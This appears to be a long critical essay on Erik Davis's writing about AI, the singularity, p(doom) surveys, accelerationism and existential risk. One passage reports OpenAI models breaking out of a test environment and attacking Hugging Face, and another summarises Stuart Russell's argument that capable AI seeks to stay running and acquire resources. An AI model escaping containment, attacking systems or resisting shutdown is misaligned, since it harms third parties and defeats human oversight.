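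The essay also shows how much the meaning of "singularity" has broadened. Altman wrote in 2017 that people were dropping the word, partly because it implies a single moment. In 2025 he used it for a gradual change, explaining that the singularity "happens bit by bit." He also predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, although the singularity got its name from the idea that life beyond it could not be predicted.

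By July 2026, Sam Altman was saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). OpenAI models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, objected that the models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that if the singularity is gradual, as Altman describes it, anyone can treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. Religious groups have often defended prophecies in a similar way, by reinterpreting the predicted event so that it has already begun. Davis's approach works well here, although the vagueness of the word "singularity" does not make the technical progress any less real.

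Altman has also put his belief into practice. He co-founded Merge Labs, a company developing interfaces between brains and computers, in a personal capacity, and OpenAI announced its backing in *Investing in Merge Labs*. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company started with $252 million and traces the company's name to the Silicon Valley idea that humans and machines will one day fuse. This is better evidence than anything in Davis's essay that such beliefs affect what people build. But it concerns brain interfaces, and doesn't show that OpenAI would have trained its language models differently under a chief executive who didn't believe in the singularity.

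### Do half of AI developers expect a disaster?

Davis wonders why the "almost fifty percent of AI developers" who see at least a ten percent chance that AI will kill everyone still go to work the next morning. The figure matches AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two big machine learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

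The survey asked people to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." Of those who answered, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents answered zero.

Davis thus described conference authors as "AI developers" and an extremely bad outcome as universal death, and he left out the assumption about machines. AI Impacts did ask some people directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," but only 149 answered, and their median estimate was 5%. Another 162 answered a narrower question about humans failing to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes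 it. AI Impacts suggests that the two groups differed by chance, or that the more specific story seemed more believable.

A larger survey the next year gave similar results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 1,321 answers to the direct question, again with a median of 5%. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. So Davis's number is reasonably accurate, provided that "kill us all" includes a future in which people survive but are severely disempowered.

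The surveys are not evidence about the Bay Area subculture, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know machine learning very well but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. These experts are unlikely to be the singularity-minded partygoers Davis describes, so he combined a description of one group with a statistic about another.

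His puzzle is more pressing for the people in charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have mentioned odds of roughly 10 to 25% and kept building. Davis suggests that existential risk may be "the ultimate thrill." Hope of a large reward is a simpler explanation. The 2022 respondents gave an extremely good outcome an average chance of 24%, against 14% for an extremely bad one, and the same economics paper examines how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. A person can make that trade without any taste for danger. It is fair to ask whether a few executives have the authority to make it for everyone else, but that question isn't about their religion.

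### What a religious pattern can show

The survey doesn't settle whether the singularity forecast is true, and neither does the idea's history, which runs back through the Omega Point. Writers on AI risk usually answer the charge that their concern is religious with arguments that have no religious premises. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make good decisions. He argues that a machine's goals may not match human values, and that a capable machine will try to stay in operation and acquire resources because doing so helps it finish its task. A system told to optimize a few things will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care about. Russell compares this to the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Davis also uses, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on the story.

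The singularity also has an argument of this kind. If AI does nearly all research, including research on AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and within five years technology might advance more than ten times faster than before. In the 2022 survey, 33% of respondents thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 46% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and the rest put the odds at about even. Researchers can debate the strength of this feedback without using religious ideas. But the argument covers only the speed of progress and doesn't support the further hopes, such as immortality, that people attach to the singularity.

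Davis's objection to singularity believers running AI is about their conduct, so it might hold even if their forecast were right. But the comparison with the rapture is flawed, because a Secretary of the Interior cannot bring about the Second Coming, and it has nothing to do with his job. An AI company might bring about a singularity, and we would surely want the people in charge to have thought about that. People who expect machines to exceed human understanding may also try to delay that day rather than hasten it, so a rule that kept all of them away from AI would exclude many of those most anxious to slow down.

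### Describing and debunking

Other writers have read AI in religious terms. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that futurists such as Moravec and Kurzweil adopted the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a perfect world replaces a corrupt one and people enter it in new bodies. He describes the pattern but mostly doesn't assess the technical forecasts. In a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle," the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism and belief in the singularity with five related ideologies and trace them to eugenics. They write to debunk these ideologies and want readers to reject the attempt to build a general artificial intelligence.

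Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* is also a debunking piece. It argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean the extinction of our species, since everyone would have merged with machines. This argument holds only if a person joined to a machine is no longer human, and it fits the 2017 essay better than the 2025 one.

Davis feels closest to Meghan O'Gieblyn, a former Christian fundamentalist whose book *God, Human, Animal, Machine* he recommended to Klein's listeners. Klein, quoted in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein reflects on AI* (2023), credits her with the point that metaphors work in both directions. People describe computers as minds, and soon they describe their own minds as computers. Altman's tweet about being a stochastic parrot is an example. In Burning Shore's *Still Expanding Those Minds* (2026), Davis also praises a newer essay in which O'Gieblyn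 compares Anthropic's way of forming its models' character to gentle parenting, which sets boundaries but encourages a child to make moral choices. Here an idea about what a machine is may affect how a company trains it, but the comparison is O'Gieblyn's and is not evidence of where Anthropic got the method.

Davis does both. In 2015 he insisted that scientific worldviews are stories too, and so he had no special right to mock anyone else's. When he discusses Altman, he drops that restraint and treats the religious form of Altman's belief as a reason to distrust him.

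He is gentler with Nick Land, the British philosopher who inspired accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological and capitalist change. In the 2026 newsletter, Davis recalls being a "fellow traveler" of the CCRU, the 1990s research group around Land. He condemns Land's "race baiting" and turn to reactionary politics but refuses to dismiss him, calling him "a real philosopher." He recommends an essay by Vincent Lê, who argues that today's accelerationists misunderstand Land. According to Lê, Land sees capitalism as an attack on the beliefs that shield humanity from its own insignificance, and expects it to end in a superintelligence indifferent to human concerns.

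Land is a much purer case of what Davis accused Altman of, because Land expects the machines to win and finds the prospect exhilarating. Davis may be more lenient with Land because he writes philosophy and doesn't run an AI company, which would fit Davis's worry about who manages AI. But if Lê is right that the accelerationists have misread Land, any influence Land has on Silicon Valley comes from ideas he doesn't hold.

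### Who would slam on the brakes?

In 2023 Davis could not imagine why anyone with real power over AI "wouldn't slam on the brakes." In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2," Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed laws that would let the government block risky training. The laws would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

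People who thought the singularity was inevitable at its present speed would have no reason to ask for any of this. These calls are strong evidence against Davis's picture of developers who have given up on steering AI, and they come from several of the people who talk most about the singularity. The idea was not entirely new to Altman, who had asked for worldwide coordination in the essay that Davis read as a capitulation.

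The companies have meanwhile kept releasing models. OpenAI shelved one in September after it fell short in alignment tests, but released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, the same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. An executive who wants everyone to slow down can still think it useless to do so alone, because competitors would take the lead. That is a kind of fatalism, but it comes from competition, and an executive with no interest in the singularity would face the same problem. Changing what the companies' leaders believe about the future would not be enough, and the remedy would be an agreement or law that binds all the companies.

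## What danger does Davis see in AI?

Davis was slow to fear AI. He opens his April 2023 essay for Burning Shore by admitting that he had long known about existential risk, Nick Bostrom's 2002 term for a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. But he had dismissed the talk about AI as Silicon Valley hype, or as the "hyper-rationalist hallucinations" of effective altruists, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. He credits *Pharmako-AI* with changing his mind. After about six months of research, he declared himself "officially Freaked As Fuck."

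Davis compares the feeling to early 2020, when some people were already lecturing their relatives about hand sanitizer, and to the start of an LSD trip that is going to be stronger than expected. These comparisons show how alarmed he was but give readers no reason to share his alarm. He finds the most terrifying forecasts believable but chooses not to go through them.

Davis accepts the familiar worries about AI, such as biased policing and mass unemployment, as "totally valid." But he thinks people favor them because they already have the words for them, and find it harder to worry that the technology "will drive everyone insane." Because language models work on language, he suspects that the worst disruption may come in the talk through which people form their ideas of themselves and each other, rather than in war or the job market.

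### Global weirding

Davis calls this prospect "global weirding." He borrows the phrase from the climate debate of the late 1990s, when people offered it as a livelier name for global warming, which also brings cold snaps and storms. He likes it because it conveys how an unstable climate feels, with endless strange weather and a threat that nobody can quite define. With AI, he means that people will lose their bearings in society, the media and private experience all at once. He expects bots smarter than their users, a surge of scams and disinformation, machine-made hits on the music charts, and unpredictable everyday dealings with institutions. In a reply to a reader of the essay, Davis called "consensus reality unraveling" one of his biggest concerns and said he could already see it happening.

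The climate comparison also has a weakness. Climate scientists can measure temperature without relying on people's impressions, but Davis has no such measure of weirdness. He admits that disorientation had been growing for about twenty years before these systems arrived, and he gives no way to tell how much of it AI adds.

The essay nevertheless ends with a hope. Davis grants that AI will do some marvelous things, such as predicting how proteins fold, but he hopes that as machines take over more of what people thought only humans could do, "a more fundamental mystery may leak through," namely the strangeness of conscious beings. He doesn't explain how this would happen. His objection to Altman's parrot tweet suggests one way. If a program can write a decent essay without being conscious, it starts to seem more remarkable that a human writer is conscious. But Davis also predicts that companies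 will design chatbots to seem sentient. If they succeed, many people will see the mystery in the chatbots instead.

### The weird and the banal

Thirteen days later, in Burning Shore's *The Weird and the Banal* (2023), Davis worried about nearly the opposite. The statistical models that police departments use are not weird at all, he writes, because they repeat the biases in their training data and so make the future out of the past. He thinks language models do something similar, since their apparent creativity relies on the "novel shuffling of a gargantuan deck of cards that already exists." ChatGPT was already producing job applications, student papers and movie scripts, and he feared "a blizzard of mediocre approximations of other mediocrities." He compares this to the navigation app Waze, which reveals a secret back street to every driver at once.

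Davis connects the two worries by arguing that the weird and the banal always come as a pair. He compares them to the sacred and the profane, since a religion partly creates its sacred places by marking them off from ordinary ones. The line between weird and banal keeps moving, because strange things become familiar and businesses sell them. His example is the slogan "Keep Austin Weird," which came from an alliance of local businesses, though it sounds like something the city's eccentrics would say. AI could likewise shock people at first and bore them soon afterward.

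Davis's two worries are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because one is about what AI produces and the other is about how its products affect the people who live among them. For example, a machine-written job application is dull, but an employer who receives a thousand applications and can't tell which applicants wrote their own is in a strange position. Holding both worries does make Davis's view harder to test, because he can count both shocking and boring results in its favor.

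The filmmaker Antero Alli suggested to Davis that weirdness may be another name for potential, meaning whatever has not happened yet. Davis therefore ends by asking whether AI will widen the field of potential "for anything other than capital," or repeat the past until human life loses its openness.

### Reshuffling and proof

In 2021, when Davis called GPT-3 a universal Tarot deck, he valued its shuffling for what readers could make of it. By 2023 he saw the same shuffling as a reason to expect mediocrity. Mathematics is a good test of that inference, because an open problem has no known answer to copy and a computer can check whether a proof is right.

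The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. It concerns bounded linear operators, a class of well-behaved rules for transforming Hilbert space, which is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such rule must map some smaller part of the space into itself, leaving aside the trivial case of a single point. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing a rule with no such part. Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

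A defender of Davis could answer that a proof is also a rearrangement, since it combines existing definitions and methods. Some of the year's results fit that description closely. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves with a high "rank," a measure of how rich a curve's rational solutions are. The searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 to raise the record from at least 29 to at least 32.

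But if combining known material counts as shuffling, human mathematicians shuffle too. Known material can be combined in so many ways that almost every combination is new, and the hard part is finding one of the rare combinations that prove a theorem. Davis may be right that models recombine what they have learned, but their work need not be mediocre as a result.

His worry holds up better outside mathematics. No program can check a movie script the way a proof checker checks a proof, and a studio may be content with a script that resembles last year's. Even in mathematics, his question about potential remains. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proof that people don't understand adds to what is known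 but does little to widen anyone's mind.

### A pirate's resignation

In October 2023 a friend told Davis that his book *TechGnosis* was among the nearly 200,000 texts in Books3, a collection of mostly pirated books that Meta and other companies had used to train AI. The comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Michael Chabon were among the authors suing Meta for copyright infringement. At least at first, Davis felt "more ironically resigned than aggrieved," as he writes in "Techgnostic Times," an essay on his website, Techgnosis.

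Davis felt he could not in good conscience join Silverman and Chabon because he had been a pirate himself. Over the decades he had downloaded huge collections of texts on esotericism, Buddhism, critical theory and stage magic, many of them under copyright, and he had relied on such material for his work as an independent scholar. He did this partly on principle, because he believed that the open logic of the library should prevail over private ownership. He had grown up on punk collage and sample-based hip-hop, and he still mourns OiNK, a music file-sharing site that closed in 2007.

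This is an honest reason for Davis not to complain, but it doesn't apply to authors who never pirated anything. He also recognizes a "huge distinction" between his own downloads and the "corporate cannibalism of intellectual labor." That distinction is most of the case against the companies, because he used other people's books to write his own, while the companies use them to build a product that can imitate the authors.

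In the 1990s Davis reviewed a book by the philosopher Manuel DeLanda, who tried to write history as a "robot historian" might. When Davis despaired of writing, he used to joke that he was at least giving some future robot historian something to read. He now thinks that the robot historian has arrived, and that if he scans an old review and puts it online, the main beneficiary may be a company that wants a little more training data.

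He concludes that writing "was always a pact with inhuman techne," the Greek word for craft or technique, and that "pacts come due." He says that *TechGnosis* made the first point in its opening chapter. He seems to mean that writing separates words from the person who speaks them, so that they can last and travel, and that a writer who accepts this bargain cannot choose the readers. This is a fair description of writing but a poor account of Books3, because people at particular companies decided to use pirated books and could have decided otherwise. Davis himself calls his attitude a "fatalism" mixed with perverse pleasure in the "dreadful, mythic, science-fiction scale of it all." Six months earlier he had accused Altman of fatalism and suggested that AI developers might enjoy the thrill of the risk.

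### What makes a risk existential?

Davis states his later view most fully in *Existential*, published in Burning Shore in June 2026. He begins with Bostrom's term "existential risk" and stresses that it includes futures in which humanity survives but with its potential curtailed. The word "existential" has since spread widely. Davis's example is a *Guardian* column by Alaina Demopoulos, who wrote that cosmetic surgery poses an "existential threat" to acting because it leaves film stars unable to make subtle expressions.

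Davis takes this seriously, because Bostrom was also concerned with the loss of human potential. But if a diminished humanity counts, somebody has to decide which losses are serious enough. His candidates include chatbot lovers, the disappearance of the undergraduate essay and pressure to edit genes that children will inherit. He argues that nobody can sort through such a list without first asking what is essential to being human and what people could do without.

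There may be no fixed answer to what a human is. Davis considers two accounts in which humans are essentially unfinished. In the "Oration on the Dignity of Man" by Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, a 15th-century philosopher whom transhumanists like to quote, God tells Adam that he, unlike the animals, has no set nature and must define his own. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people exist first and become something only through what they choose and do.

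People have always worked on themselves through art, ethics, religion and sport, practices the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk calls "anthropotechnics." Davis argues that machines and the corporations behind them are now taking over this work. A religion or a philosophy gives people a new story about themselves, but a technology can change the body or the mind directly, and so shut off other possibilities. He mentions longevity treatments that only the very rich can afford, and the tens of thousands of people in San Francisco he imagines spending every waking moment at their screens with AI agents. He says that "something like speciation is in the air."

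The obvious objection is that Davis stretches the precise term "existential risk" to cover every cultural loss. Bostrom's category is useful because it picks out the few dangers that are both global and permanent, so that people can prioritize them. Stiff faces in Hollywood are neither global nor permanent, and universities could bring back the undergraduate essay next year. Davis also plays on two meanings of "existential", since an existential risk threatens humanity's existence, while an existential question is about how to live.

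Davis can reply by pointing to Bostrom's clause about lost potential. Judging that humanity has lost its potential requires some idea of what it had the potential to be. For example, Altman has called the merger of humans and machines probably the best outcome available, while Truthdig's critic counts it as extinction. They could agree on every fact about that future and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what a human being is.

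The reply works only for that clause. Everyone's death would be a catastrophe on any theory of human nature, so at least part of the list does not depend on such a theory. Davis also does not consider a test that his own argument suggests. If people are essentially unfinished, the worst changes are those that prevent any further change, which restores Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent. Inherited genetic changes might meet this test, though chatbot lovers probably would not. The test would still leave some disputes unsettled, since transhumanists quote Pico to defend the same alterations that worry Davis.

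### Dread, billboards and the writer

Davis thinks that existential risks produce existential dread, and that people can learn from this dread. He took the phrase from a *New York Times* profile of Hany Farid, an expert on faked images who no longer trusts his own eyes. The profile's print headline was "The Existential Dread of a Deepfake Expert." Davis places this feeling in a tradition that includes the mystics' dark night of the soul, Kierkegaard's "sickness unto death" and the philosopher Karl Jaspers's "boundary situations." He applies Jaspers's phrase to whole eras in which accepted values collapse, although Jaspers mainly meant things every person faces, such as death and guilt. Davis thinks the tradition offers no way out of the dread but can deepen people's encounter with it.

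Davis had also planned to write about the existentialist books he read when he was young, and about the Beats and hippies who answered the atomic bomb with pranks and "desperate freedom." He gave up because a language model could produce a reasonable imitation of that essay. After forty years as a writer, he says, "I don't know what it means to do this anymore." He complains that Substack, which hosts his newsletter *Burning Shore*, is full of machine-written text. He considered suspending the newsletter but decided to let its form loosen instead, and he was still publishing in July.

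Davis had once been more cheerful about this. In another reply under the 2023 essay, he imagined having GPT write first drafts for him to rework, and said he rather liked how its "plausible but not excellent" imitation pushed him to be more creative. His change of mood is evidence of how AI has affected one experienced writer. It fits his fear of mediocrity better than his fear of madness, because he was discouraged by AI writing that was adequate.

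"Existential" also describes the advertisements for AI companies that, according to the *San Francisco Chronicle*, fill almost half the city's billboard space. One notorious example reads "Stop Hiring Humans," but most are just a few blunt words on a plain background, and many residents can't understand them. Davis compares them to the billboards in the film *They Live* (1988), which hide commands from alien rulers. He concedes that the film's commands address the masses, while the AI companies are advertising to businesses and investors. That would also explain why the ads confuse residents, since they don't need to make sense to people who will never buy the product. Davis still sees in them "the unforgiving telegraphy of power." The ads are both weird and banal. In a *Burning Shore* note that March, Davis (2026) had summarized the essayist Sam Kriss's description of them as "at once dull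 and incomprehensible."

### Almost no policy

Davis proposes almost no policy. In 2023 he wanted the people in charge of AI to slow down, but did not say who should make them or how. He came closest to discussing government in Burning Shore's *God is a Fiery Accelerant* (2025), an essay about the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir. Davis had expected Silicon Valley's libertarians to fall out with the conservative Christians in Donald Trump's coalition. He admits he was wrong and now sees the two groups merging into a Christian transhumanism, with Thiel as its power broker.

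Thiel had been warning that a world government could rise to power in the name of peace and safety and stifle technology with regulation, much as some Christians expect the Antichrist to take power. He ranked this danger alongside nuclear war and runaway AI. Davis calls the ranking "bonkers" and points out that Thiel, who fears a global surveillance state, co-founded a company that manages surveillance data for governments.

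But Davis shares some of Thiel's fear. He finds it hard to imagine a global authority that is strong enough to stop climate change but not open to terrible abuse. In his "darkest hours," he suspects that only an "unacceptably oppressive and cruel" regime could apply the brakes in time. He doesn't consider any option between that regime and no brakes at all. Governments already restrict dangerous technologies without a world government, and the laws that Amodei proposed in November 2026 are far milder than anything Davis imagines.

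His practical advice is for individuals. In 2023 he recommended getting tips on music, restaurants and movies from other people instead of algorithms, and in 2025 he gave two talks in Berkeley on how to stay sane amid the strangeness. In early 2026 he recommended *Moby-Dick* and other long classics as "ballast in the midst of the digital deluge." Following this advice may well help a reader think more clearly, but it doesn't constrain what AI companies do.
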